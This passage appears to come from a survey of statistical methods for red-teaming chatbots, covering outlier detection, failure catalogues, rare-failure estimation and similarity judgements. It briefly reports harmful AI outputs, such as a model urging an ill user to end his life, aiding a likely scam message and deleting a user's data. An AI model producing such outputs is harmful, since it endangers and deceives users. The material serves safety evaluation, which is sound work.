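*Text-ADBench* (Xiao and Fan, 2025) tested outlier detectors on 12 datasets in which one kind of text counted as normal and other kinds as unusual. When the best of 33 embeddings was chosen for each dataset, nearest-neighbour distance with k = 3 had the highest average AUROC, 0.91. A red-teamer who doesn't yet know what the outliers are can't choose the embedding that way. Averaged over all the embeddings, the AUROC was 0.78 for both nearest-neighbour distance and local outlier factor (LOF).

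Results depended even more on what made a text unusual. When the unusual texts were Wikipedia entries on a different subject, the nearest-neighbour score had an average AUROC between 0.84 and 0.95. When the normal texts were positive IMDB film reviews and the unusual ones were negative reviews, the average was 0.57, barely better than guessing. A chatbot's hostile replies might be just as hard to detect if they stay on topic.

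When asked to rate how unusual each text was, Mistral-7B, a small open model, scored 0.73 on the IMDB reviews, compared with 0.55 for nearest-neighbour distance on embeddings from a version of the same model. Across all 12 datasets, however, the ratings averaged 0.56, compared with 0.79 for nearest-neighbour distance. Current models are far more capable, so they would probably be better raters.

### How the comparison set changes the score

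Every outlier score depends on the comparison set. If the red-teamer adds five outputs from another model that are identical to the false medical claim in the ten-output example, that claim's nearest-neighbour distance falls from 1 to 0, although the claim is still false.

Ordinary text can also be an outlier. *Human Texts Are Outliers* (2025) reports average cosine distances of 0.30 between machine-written texts, 0.47 between human-written texts and 1.60 between the two groups, so almost any human text would stand out in a comparison set of machine-written text.

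The right comparison set depends on what the red-teamer wants to find. Outputs from the previous version of the target model help reveal new behaviour. Other outputs for the same input show whether the model is inconsistent, and comparison with a collection of acceptable outputs shows departures from acceptable behaviour. A set of successful attacks is a poor choice for finding harm, because its most unusual item may be a mislabelled refusal.

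### Groups that hide their own members

As the five added medical claims illustrate, outlier detection can miss a failure that occurs repeatedly. If an attacker finds a new failure and triggers it 20 times, each output has 19 close neighbours, so all 20 will score as normal with k = 10. Clustering doesn't flag them either, since a density method would probably put them in their own cluster.

A larger k can reveal such a group. Breunig and colleagues showed this with groups of 10, 35 and 500 points. Points in the smallest group were strong outliers for k between 10 and 35. Points in the group of 35 became outliers only at k = 45, when their neighbourhoods began to include points from the largest group. Breunig and colleagues therefore recommend computing LOF over a range of k and keeping each item's highest value.

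Another solution is to measure each new output only against a separate comparison set, so that new outputs can't be one another's neighbours. If the new version of a chatbot leaks the same phone number 200 times and the old version never leaked one, all 200 outputs will be far from the old version's outputs. This only works if the comparison set doesn't contain the same failure.

### Whether outliers are harmful

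Searching for outliers finds harmful outputs only if they tend to be unusual. Ganguly and colleagues built a safety filter, T3, on that assumption. They collected about 40,000 safe chatbot requests and used three embedding models to measure each new text's position relative to its neighbours among those requests. T3 flags texts whose measurements would be unusual for a safe request, and its training uses no harmful examples.

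On one collection of social-media posts, T3 caught 95% of the offensive texts while wrongly flagging only 2% of the safe ones. At the same catch rate, nine standard outlier methods mostly wrongly flagged more than 90% of the safe texts, so whether harmful texts are outliers depends on the measure.

T3 may have done well partly by telling posts from requests rather than by detecting harm, because the offensive texts were posts and the safe ones were requests to a chatbot. It was less consistent on harmful texts that were also requests. Its two versions had AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.97 on AdvBench, but 0.76 and 0.81 on HarmBench, and 0.58 and 0.68 on XSTest, which focuses on requests near the line between harmless and harmful.

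T3 did not do much better than guessing when the comparison set already contained the kind of output it was meant to detect, and neither did any other method. Ganguly and colleagues used pairs of chatbot replies in which people had preferred one to the other, and treated the preferred replies as safe. Many of these contained profanity, and the cosine similarity between preferred and rejected replies was above 0.95.

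These experiments mostly concern inputs, but the same limitation applies to outputs. A common mistake, like the pharmacy chatbot's failure to warn about paracetamol, looks normal among the model's other answers.

### From a ranked list to a decision

Even a good score leaves a lot of reading. Suppose 10 of 10,000 outputs are harmful and a detector has T3's best rates, catching 95% of them with 2% false alarms. It would flag nine or ten harmful outputs and about 200 harmless ones. Sorting them out, or triage, could work as follows:

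1. Merge near-identical outputs and rank the rest, preferably with more than one score.
2. Read the highest-ranked outputs together with their inputs, and a random sample of the others to check what the ranking misses.
3. Send the same input to the target model many more times, and try a few rewordings, to see whether the behaviour recurs.
4. Decide whether the output is noise, a known failure or a new one.

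| Decision | Typical evidence | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | The output is harmless, or a fault in the test caused it | Record the reason and fix the test if necessary |
| Known failure | It is harmful and fits an existing category | Add it to that category |
| New failure | It is harmful and fits no category | Describe it and look for other inputs that cause it |

A harmful output may still be a real failure even if it doesn't recur. A failure with a 1% chance of appearing on each try has about a 37% chance of being absent from 100 further tries. Adding harmless oddities to the comparison set keeps similar outputs off the list, but this is risky because a dangerous output that resembles them would also rank lower.

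### WeirdChat's catalogue of unexpected behaviour

Researchers can also search directly for strange behaviour instead of waiting for it to turn up among existing outputs. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) describes a catalogue of more than 1,300 behavioural patterns from six open-weight models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma 4 31B, with over 175,000 annotated transcripts. The research lab Transluce released the catalogue in July 2026.

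The researchers looked for behaviour that a single user message could trigger. One search method used a model's internals to adjust messages toward a chosen behaviour, and another generated and tested many messages. A judge then answered yes-or-no questions to decide whether each output showed the behaviour.

The judge's instructions needed repeated correction because automated searches tend to exploit any gap in them. An early version of the self-harm judge counted advice to put ice on the skin as harmful. People labelled transcripts found by the search, and a language model revised the instructions until the judge's labels consistently matched the human labels.

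Chowdhury and colleagues then grouped similar messages into patterns and generated many more outputs for each pattern to estimate how often the behaviour occurred. Some behaviours appeared in 1% of outputs and others almost every time. Finally, a language model ranked the entries by how surprising or potentially dangerous they were, and the researchers converted the ranking into Elo scores, the type of rating used in chess.

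In WeirdChat, "unexpected" means contrary to how people think a chatbot should behave, rather than statistically unusual. The searches targeted harm to users, inappropriate behaviour, bad advice, misinformation and false accounts of the model's own actions. The catalogue can therefore include behaviour that is common for a given message, which an outlier score would miss. But searches aimed at these problems are less likely to find ones that nobody thought to look for.

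The examples show that strangeness and harm have little to do with each other. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered an English question about an ethical dilemma in Russian, which is very odd but mostly harmless. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B told a seriously ill user to end his life to spare his family the cost of his care, in a reply that also included the usual crisis-line advice. The ranking combines surprise and danger, so a developer can't tell from a high Elo score which of the two an entry has.

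The number of kinds of failure also can't be read from the 1,300 patterns, because the researchers grouped the messages that triggered the behaviour, and the same behaviour could appear under several patterns.

### Worsening user sentiment as a signal

*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI has used people's reactions to find failures in real conversations. Judges read past ChatGPT conversations from users who allowed OpenAI to use their data. They look for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse, then assess whether something the chatbot did could have caused this. Other steps group the problems by theme.

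Here, the user's mood is compared with their mood earlier in the conversation, and a problem counts as unexpected if nobody had told the judges to look for it. Conversations with worsening sentiment were about twice as likely to violate the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. Worsening sentiment is therefore a useful but far from sufficient sign of a violation. If 1% of the other conversations contained a violation, only about 2% of those with worsening sentiment would.

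Some of the problems would be almost impossible to find by scoring outputs one at a time. In one conversation, ChatGPT ended eight messages in a row with the same offer to continue instead of doing the next step. Each message was ordinary, and only the repetition annoyed the user. In another, ChatGPT was given an ambiguous request and wrote a spreadsheet macro that deleted whole rows. The mistake became clear only when the user reported losing all their data.

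To check the method, Sheahan compared its findings with known differences between models. The judges correctly found, for example, that GPT-5 had a less casual tone than GPT-4o and made fewer untrue statements. This is good evidence that the judges detect real differences, but it doesn't show what share of unknown problems they find.

In a separate test, judges rated the severity of problems from 0 to 7 in conversations that human experts had labelled. More capable judges were better at detecting problems and rating their severity, and GPT-5 did better than the older o3 and o1. Problems were more common in the test than in real use, so a larger share of the judges' flags would probably be false alarms in practice.

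The signal can also miss harm that doesn't upset the user. In one case, ChatGPT helped write a message asking someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The judges examined the conversation only because the message expressed distress, which they mistook for the user's own. Sheahan calls this "a fortunate catch", and the judges might have missed a scammer with a more cheerful message.

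## Estimating rare and unseen failures

A search for outliers can only find failures that occurred during testing. Others may appear after release, when a chatbot answers millions of questions instead of thousands. Red-teamers can estimate how common such failures might be and how many kinds testing has missed, but these estimates depend on assumptions that red teaming often violates.

### How many outputs it takes to see a failure

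If a failure has probability p on each independent try, the chance of seeing it at least once in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A failure with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has a 9.5% chance of appearing in 1,000 outputs. A red-teamer would need about 30,000 outputs for a 95% chance of seeing it. If a chatbot gives a million similar answers a day, the failure will happen about 100 times a day.

The same formula shows how high the failure rate could still be when a test finds no failures. If the failure rate p were 0.3%, a sample of 1,000 outputs would contain no failures only about 5% of the time, because (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. When 1,000 outputs contain no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 0.3%. For a sample of n outputs, where n is larger than about 30, the bound is roughly 3/n, so ruling out a rate above 1 in a million takes about three million outputs without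 a failure.

These formulas use a single probability, but some requests are much more likely to succeed than others. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) therefore assigns each harmful request its own success probability, and estimates the attack success rate at N tries from a smaller number of tries per request. Using only the average probability can overstate how many requests will succeed. If every request has a 1% chance per try, about 63% of requests will succeed at least once in 100 tries. If half have a 2% chance and the rest have none, the average is still 1%, but only about 43% will succeed.

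### Counting kinds of failure that nobody has seen

Ecologists have long had to estimate how many species they missed. In the early 1940s Alexander Steven Corbet, who had trapped butterflies in Malaya for two years, wanted to know how many new species he would catch in another two years. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes how Efron and Thisted later treated Shakespeare's works as a sample and his words as species. They concluded that he probably knew at least 35,000 words that don't appear in those works.

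Evidence about undetected species comes almost entirely from the rare species that were detected. *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* explains that abundant species would appear in any sample, so they carry almost no information about the undetected ones.

Suppose a red-teamer sorts 100 failures into 12 clusters. Five clusters contain one failure each and two contain two each. Let f₁ be the number of kinds seen once and f₂ the number seen twice. The Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good developed from wartime work with Alan Turing, is

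chance that the next failure is a new kind ≈ f₁ / n = 5/100 = 5%.

To see why, we can remove one of the 100 failures at random and check whether its kind appears among the other 99. It will be missing only if the removed failure was the sole member of its cluster, which is true of 5 of the 100.

The Chao1 estimator gives a lower bound on the total number of kinds:

kinds ≥ kinds seen + f₁² / (2f₂) = 12 + 25/4 = 18.25.

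If a kind of failure occurs λ times on average in a sample of this size, and its count follows a Poisson distribution, its chances of appearing zero times, once and twice are e^−λ, λe^−λ and λ²e^−λ/2. Summing these over all kinds gives the expected values of f₀, f₁ and f₂, the numbers of kinds seen zero times, once and twice. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality implies that, for these expected values, f₁² is at most f₀ × 2f₂, so f₀ is at least f₁²/(2f₂). The two sides are equal only if all kinds are equally common, which real failures aren't, so the true number of unseen kinds is probably higher. There could also be any number of kinds too rare to affect the counts.

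"At least 18" is only an estimate. *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation* also gives a bias-corrected version, which replaces the added term with f₁(f₁ − 1) / (2(f₂ + 1)) and works even when f₂ is zero. The corrected version gives 15.3 kinds here, but its derivation assumes that all species are equally common.

Chao1 is also very sensitive to how the red-teamer draws the clusters. If the clustering algorithm wrongly splits one of the two clusters seen twice, there are 13 clusters, with seven seen once and one seen twice. The Good-Turing estimate rises only from 5% to 7%, but the Chao1 estimate rises from 18 to 37.5.

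The Good-Turing figure has a wide margin of error too. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a guarantee by McAllester and Ortiz that, with probability at least 1 − γ, the error is no more than

1/n + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ) / n).

With 100 failures and 95% confidence, the guaranteed bound on the error is 52 percentage points, which is useless for an estimate of 5%. The bound covers the worst case, and typical errors are much smaller. But a red-teamer would need 10,000 failures to guarantee an error of no more than about 5 points.

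### When the attacker adapts

Good-Turing and Chao1 assume that failures are independent draws from a distribution that doesn't change. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied such estimators to fuzzers, programs that find bugs by feeding generated inputs to other software. It treated inputs as individual animals and the behaviours they trigger as species. If a bug would count as a new behaviour, the chance that the next input triggers a new behaviour is an upper limit on the chance that it exposes a bug. This limit is useful when testing has found no bugs. A red-teamer who has found no failures could do the same with clusters of ordinary outputs, as long as a failure would form its own cluster.

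Many fuzzers adapt, choosing new inputs that resemble earlier successful ones. Böhme ran one such fuzzer on six programs for a total of 8.2 months of computing, and the estimates were still reasonably accurate. But *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) later found that the usual estimators substantially underestimate the remaining risk, because an adaptive fuzzer becomes more likely to find a given error as it learns. When the estimate looks low enough to stop, the fuzzer might have to run for orders of magnitude longer before the actual risk is that low.

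Automated attackers that learn from their successes have the same problem, and repetition makes it worse. Suppose an attacker follows every new success with a slight rewording that also works. Every kind then occurs at least twice, so f₁ is zero and the Good-Turing estimate of the chance of a new kind is 0%, even if the attacker is still finding new kinds every hour. A partial remedy is to stop training the attacker and then draw a new set of independent attacks from it. The estimate will then be valid for that attacker, but not for a different attacker or for ordinary users.

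*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) applies Good-Turing to the situations a machine-learning system meets in use. It extends the estimate beyond situations that never occur in the data to include those that occur too few times for a reliable test.

### Unseen-species estimates for language models

*Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) used these ideas to estimate how many different answers a chatbot could give. Its system, KnowSum, collects many answers to one prompt, removes invalid ones, clusters the rest, and counts how many clusters occur once, twice and so on. It then predicts how many new clusters would appear in a further sample t times as large.

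The unsmoothed formula for this prediction is t·f₁ − t²·f₂ + t³·f₃ − …, which goes wrong when t is large. In the 12-cluster example with t = 10, the first two terms are 50 − 200 = −150 new kinds. KnowSum therefore uses a smoothed version,

new kinds = Σ −(−t)ˢ × P(s or more successes in k trials) × fₛ, summed from s = 1 to k,

where each trial succeeds with probability 1/(t + 1). With k = 6, and if the other five clusters all have more than six members, the prediction is 2.4 new kinds.

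To measure diversity, Li and colleagues asked each of nine chatbots 1,000 times for a possible use of language models and 1,000 times for a dream job. They treated two answers as the same if their embeddings were closer than a threshold. They set this threshold to the median distance between each answer and its 10 nearest neighbours from the same chatbot, pooling the distances across all nine chatbots. The threshold therefore depends on which chatbots are compared, and adding a very repetitive one could lower it and split the other chatbots' answers into more clusters.

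For most of the chatbots, the observed answers made up about 23% of the estimated total. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the most distinct uses (696 of an estimated 3,013), but Mistral-7B had the highest estimated total (3,155, with 658 observed). When Li and colleagues replaced the median with other quantiles from 0.2 to 0.7, the share stayed between 20% and 25% for the six most varied chatbots.

That stability may come partly from the formula. These totals use t = 100, meaning 100,000 further answers. With that t and k = 6, any chatbot whose answers were all different would have a share of 15%, however many more answers it could give. Li and colleagues found that their predictions closely matched held-out data, but they tested this on names of theorems and diseases, with t no higher than 3. The ranking of chatbots by estimated total is therefore much less certain than the number of answers seen.

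### Forecasting the worst query at deployment scale

Species estimators count kinds, but a developer may be worried about one particular failure that testing never produced. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues forecast such failures from a small test. The main idea is that a query can have a measurable chance of causing a failure even if it has never caused one. They call this chance the query's elicitation probability. The forecast takes five steps:

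1. Draw a few hundred queries from the same distribution as the queries expected after release.
2. Estimate each query's elicitation probability p, and convert it to a score ψ = −ln(−ln p).
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, compute the share of queries that score at least that high.
4. Fit a straight line, ln(share) = aψ + b.
5. For a deployment with n queries, set the share to 1/n, read the score off the line, and convert it back to a probability.

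The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which shows that the largest values from many distributions follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, in which the logarithm of the share falls in a straight line as the score rises.

As a simplified example, suppose the most dangerous query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the most dangerous in 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and on the fitted line it shrinks by another third with every tenfold increase in queries:

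| Number of queries | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 0.002 | 0.017 |

A test with 1,000 queries and one output each would almost certainly show no failures, but 100,000 queries would probably include one that fails about once in 60 tries.

The forecast can also give the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, or the chance of at least one failure when each query gets one output. If pᵢ is the elicitation probability of query i, that chance is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). It can be high even if every pᵢ is low. For example, it is 63% for 100,000 queries that each have an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000.

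Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written queries per substance. They used tests with 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was still a factor of about 50, so some errors must have been very large. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance. This happened 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

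Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but misses other wordings of the same information. In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 outputs per query and checked for a keyword. The forecasts remained accurate, and in 75% of cases they correctly predicted whether any query would fail more than half the time.

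The forecasts depend on only ten queries, so an unlucky sample can make them inaccurate. They also assume that people will send the same kinds of queries after release as in the test. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who change their queries in response to the model, as most red-teamers and real attackers do.

### Importance sampling

Estimating a tiny elicitation probability by repeated sampling takes a lot of compute. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (April 2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues first showed how much testers can miss by checking only one output. They sent 313 undisguised harmful requests to five small open models.

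| Model | Requests with a harmful output, one try | Requests with at least one in 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The fifth model, Llama-3.2-1B, went from 16.6% to 99.5%.

To avoid taking 10,000 samples per request, they used importance sampling. They modified a copy of the target model so that it produced harmful outputs more often, sampled from the copy, and corrected for the change:

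estimated probability = (1/k) × Σ [P_target(output) / P_copy(output)] × h(output),

where k is the number of samples and h is 1 if a judge labels the output harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose the target model produces a harmful output once in 10,000 tries and the copy does so every other time. If the copy produces the various harmful outputs in the same proportions as the target, each one has a weight of 1/5,000. Of 500 samples about 250 are harmful, and the estimate is 250/5,000/500 = 0.0001. With 500 samples from the target model itself, there would be a 95% chance of seeing no harmful output at all.

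Angell and colleagues matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Their reference values came from 10,000 plain samples, so a probability of 1 in 10,000 was based on about one harmful output. They left out requests for which plain sampling found no harmful outputs, so the comparison can't confirm the smallest estimates, one of which was 5 in a trillion.

Rewording a request often changed the probability by several orders of magnitude, even though the rewordings were not meant as attacks. A low estimate for one wording is therefore weak evidence of safety. Angell and colleagues used estimates for 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to closely predict the worst case among the rest. But they split the requests at random, so both groups probably included different wordings of the same request, which makes this an easier test than predicting the worst case among entirely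 new requests.

Importance sampling needs access to the target model's weights, and its accuracy depends on the modified copy it samples from. Suppose half the target's harmful outputs are insults and half are false medical claims, but the copy almost never makes medical claims. Most estimates will then be about half the true value. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such copies and other methods reproduce a model's rare outputs, using a billion responses from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model, to establish what its rare outputs look like. No method was both faithful and computationally efficient. Prompting and the kind of modification that Angell and colleagues used stopped improving after about 100,000 model runs. The benchmark measures how closely the samples match the model's actual rare outputs, not the error in the estimated probability, so it doesn't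 show that Angell and colleagues' estimates were wrong.

The judge's mistakes can also distort the estimate more than in plain sampling. In the example, a refusal has a weight of about 2 because the target model refuses twice as often as the copy. If the judge labels a single refusal as harmful, the estimate rises by 2/500 = 0.004, which is 40 times the true probability.

### RareTrap and models without open weights

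Developers of commercial models rarely release the weights. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (September 2026), Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues describe RareTrap, a method that needs only the target model's outputs. It breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. For instance, one test measured how often Qwen3-14B wrote at least 20,000 tokens in reply to a short prompt:

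1. RareTrap sent 1,000 random prompts. The longest 10% of replies had at least 330 tokens.
2. It made small random changes to the prompts behind those replies, and kept only changes whose replies still had at least 330 tokens, until it again had 1,000 samples. The longest 10% now had at least 562 tokens.
3. It repeated the process from 562 tokens. This time 39.4% of the samples reached 20,000.

The estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.394 = 0.0039, from 2,800 prompts in total.

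RareTrap saves more prompts over plain sampling as the event gets rarer. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, it estimated a probability of 0.00034 from 3,700 prompts. Plain sampling with the same number of prompts would have produced about one reply showing the behaviour. Eshra and colleagues also advertise results from as few as 200 prompts, but the behaviour in those cases was so common that the program stopped after plain sampling.

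The estimates apply only to the distribution of prompts used. A small language model turns random numbers into 40-token prompts, which do not resemble real users' questions. When another model generated the prompts, the estimate for Nemotron Nano 9B fell from 0.545 to 0.0093. Eshra and colleagues therefore present the figures as a way to compare models on the same prompts, not as failure rates in real use. Among ten open-weight models given prompts from the same generator, the estimated probability of a 20,000-token reply ranged from 0.0013 for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning to 1 for Phi-4-reasoning.

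In four comparisons with plain sampling, the average RareTrap estimate fell within the 95% confidence interval. Eshra and colleagues don't claim that the method is accurate for much smaller probabilities. They also tested it only on very long and very repetitive replies, whose severity is easy to score on a scale. Many harmful behaviours have no such scale. For example, an agent either deletes the customer's files or doesn't, and a yes-or-no label gives RareTrap no intermediate levels of severity to follow.

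### Varied responses to one prompt

A red-teamer who wants to find failures but doesn't need to estimate their probability can look for varied responses to a single prompt. *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty, 2026) found that both more responses and more varied responses exposed more failures. A method that favoured varied responses found about as many failures as large-scale plain sampling, with 8% to 29% of the computation. After safety training on failures found this way, the attack success rate was 24%, compared with 36% after training on failures from plain sampling.

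Selecting unusually varied responses helps find harmful ones because harmful responses usually differ in meaning from refusals. It would probably help less with a failure such as a wrong dose in an otherwise normal answer. The selected responses also can't be used to estimate how often users would see a failure, because the selection deliberately overrepresents rare responses.

### What each method needs

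| Method | Prompts | Labels | Access to the target model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection formula | Independent tries at a fixed task | Harmful or not | Outputs |
| Good-Turing and Chao1 | Independent draws from a fixed distribution | Reliable sorting into kinds | Outputs |
| Extreme-value forecasting | A sample that represents use after release | Harmful or not, or a fixed target sentence | Token probabilities, or many outputs per query |
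| Importance sampling | Chosen requests | Harmful or not | Weights |
| RareTrap | A distribution the tester can adjust in small steps | Severity on a scale | Outputs |
| Varied responses | Chosen requests | Harmful or not | Control over how the model generates responses |

For rare failures, the judge's false alarms can matter more than the number of samples. If a judge wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 acceptable outputs, a failure that occurs in 1 in 10,000 outputs will appear to occur in about 11 in 10,000, however many outputs the red-teamer collects. Plain sampling produces few flagged outputs, so a person can check them all, but with importance sampling about half the outputs may be flagged, so it makes sense to check those with the largest weights first.

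## Asking people and models to judge similarity

People can judge directly whether two outputs are alike, and embeddings and word overlap are substitutes for that judgement. Researchers mostly collect such judgements to test automatic measures, but a red-teamer can also use them to score a campaign. The five common designs differ greatly in cost.

| Design | Question | Judgements for 10 outputs | Judgements for 100 outputs | Result |
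|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate a pair | How similar are these two? | 45 | 4,950 | Similarity matrix |
| Odd one out | Which of these three does not fit? | 120 | 161,700 | Similarity matrix, after fitting a model |
| Sort into piles | Which of these belong together? | 10 placements | 100 placements | Similarity matrix |
| Rate a set | How diverse is this set? | 1 | 1 | One score |
| Compare two sets | Which set is more diverse? | 1 per pair of sets | 1 per pair of sets | Share of comparisons won |

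These counts are for one rater who judges every combination. Most studies ask several people about each item, which multiplies the cost.

### Rating pairs

With n outputs, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs to rate. The red-teamer averages each pair's ratings across raters and enters the averages in a matrix, as *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) describes for images rated from 0 to 10. If the red-teamer rescales the ratings to run from 0 to 1, one minus their average over all pairs is a diversity score.

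Pair ratings are slow to collect but accurate. *Mapping Images to Psychological Similarity Spaces Using Neural Networks* (2018) cites a comparison on 40 sounds (780 pairs) in which pair ratings were more reliable than sorting. *Generalizing Psychological Similarity Spaces to Unseen Stimuli* (2019) warns that participants may change their way of rating partway through a long session, which can undo some of that advantage.

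A matrix of human ratings may also be unsuitable for the Vendi Score. Suppose raters compare an insult, a reply that leaks a phone number, and a rude reply that also leaks one. They give the third reply a similarity of 1 to each of the others, but give the first two a similarity of 0 to each other. Dividing this matrix by 3, the number of replies, gives eigenvalues of 0.80, 0.33 and −0.14. The Vendi Score can't be calculated from these because it takes the logarithm of each eigenvalue, and the logarithm of a negative number is undefined.

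### Choosing the odd one out

In an odd-one-out task, a rater sees three outputs and picks the one that doesn't fit, which implies that the other two are the most similar pair. Raters don't have to agree on what a 3 out of 5 means, an advantage that *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) points out. They still often choose differently. On photographs of objects, even the best possible predictor would match people's choices only about 67% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

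A set of n items has n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 possible triplets, so researchers usually collect only a sample. Wilber, Kwak and Belongie (2014), in *Cost-Effective HITs for Relative Similarity Comparisons*, studied a related question, whether one item is more like a second or a third. They found that simple changes to how the task appears on screen can lead to much better embeddings.

The most obvious similarity score, how often raters keep two outputs together when shown a third, can be misleading. In the earlier example of six identical insults, three identical phone numbers and one medical claim, suppose raters choose at random when all three outputs are alike. They would then keep two phone numbers together in 92% of their triplets but two insults in only 67%, although both pairs are exact copies. The insults score lower because the third output in their triplets is more often another insult.

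Researchers therefore fit a model to the choices, as *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023) explains. One such method is *VICE* (2022), which gives every item a list of numbers and computes a similarity s for each pair from these lists. It then adjusts the numbers until they predict people's choices well, where

P(A and B remain together) = e^s(A,B) / (e^s(A,B) + e^s(A,C) + e^s(B,C)).

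With three identical insults, the formula gives each pair a probability of one third, so the random choices no longer make the insults look less alike.

### Sorting and arranging

A rater who sorts outputs into piles places each output once instead of judging every pair. In free sorting the rater decides how many piles to make, and in constrained sorting the researcher does. One rater's sort gives each pair a similarity of either 1 (same pile) or 0 (different piles), so the average over raters is more informative. If 7 of 10 raters put two outputs in the same pile, their similarity is 0.7. A matrix built this way never has negative eigenvalues, so it is safe to use for the Vendi Score.

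Raters can also arrange items on a screen, with similar ones close together. Researchers have used this for sets of 118 and 144 images, with 20 participants each. Rating every pair in the smaller set would have taken 6,903 judgements per person. Texts are harder to arrange than images because the rater has to remember what each one says. A flat screen also distorts some distances, as a two-dimensional map of embeddings does.

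### Rating whole sets

*Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (Tevet and Berant, 2020) is the founding study of whether people can judge the diversity of a set of texts. In its pilot experiments, graduate students gave low diversity ratings to varied but low-quality sets, and they found it difficult to judge sets of more than ten responses.

To reduce the bias from quality, the main study asked crowdworkers to rate the quality of one response first and then to ignore quality when they rated diversity. The workers also had to write a response before they started, which ensured that they had read the question. Red-teamers would need similar precautions, since a set of garbled but varied harmful outputs could otherwise get a low diversity rating.

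For the main test, one group of workers wrote five responses that differed as much as possible in content. They then rephrased a single response five times to make a set with the same content in different wording. Other workers rated each set from 1 to 5, with ten ratings per set. The table shows the share of sets that each measure, using its best cutoff, correctly classified as having varied content or the same content. Guessing would get 50%.

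| Measure | Story endings | Replies to comments | Completions of a three-word prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings of the set | 95% | 81% | 89% |
| Sentence embeddings | 90% | 79% | 81% |
| Share of distinct word runs | 77% | 67% | 68% |

People did best on all three tasks, but their lead over embeddings was small for replies. Embedding models have improved greatly since 2020, so the gap may be smaller now.

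Tevet and Berant also asked raters specifically about content or form. The question about content worked about as well as the general one. But for replies, ratings of form identified the sets with varied content 79% of the time, even though the writers had varied the wording in both kinds of set. Either raters found it hard to separate content from form, or responses that differ in content inevitably also differ more in form.

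Rating whole sets also cost much less than rating pairs ($360 compared with $1,120 in an experiment with 200 sets). Tevet and Berant recommend set ratings partly because those ratings correlated better with temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words (0.81, compared with 0.74 for pairs). That comparison is weak evidence, though, partly because they saved money by using sets of five responses instead of ten for the pair ratings. Word overlap also correlated with temperature more strongly than either kind of rating (0.89). This suggests that temperature mostly changed the wording, so the test doesn't show which design is better for judging meaning.

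Like any single score, a set rating also doesn't identify which outputs are alike.

### Separating meaning from form

More recent work again uses pairs to find out what makes people call two outputs similar. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) chose 90 pairs of chatbot responses to open-ended questions, covering a broad range of embedding similarity. They edited some pairs to vary their form, such as headings and bullet points.

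Eight people took part, and three of them rated each pair. In the first round, they rated overall similarity from 1 (as different as two answers to the question could be) to 5 (nearly identical). A day later, they rated the same pairs separately for meaning and form. They didn't get the second set of instructions until then, so the distinction couldn't influence their overall ratings.

Overall similarity depended mostly on meaning. Its correlation with meaning was 0.71 after controlling for form, and its correlation with form was 0.33 after controlling for meaning. Three specially prepared pairs, which differed in content but had the same headings, bullet points and other formatting, also suggest that form had some influence. Raters scored them lower on meaning than other pairs with low embedding similarity, but the same or slightly higher overall. A red-teamer who asks only for overall similarity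 may therefore get answers that partly reflect formatting.

The researchers then compared the ratings with automatic measures. The correlation between embedding similarity and rated meaning was only 0.417. A measure called InfoMatch, which uses the same embedding model on individual sentences, reached 0.606. It finds the closest match in response B for each sentence in response A and averages the similarities to get P. It does the same from B to A to get R, and then computes

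InfoMatch = 2PR / (P + R).

Suppose response A contains an insult and a phone number, and response B contains only the same insult. If the phone number's best match in B has a similarity of 0.2, then P = (1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6 and R = 1, so InfoMatch is 0.75. An embedding of the whole response can hide this difference because it represents all the content at once.

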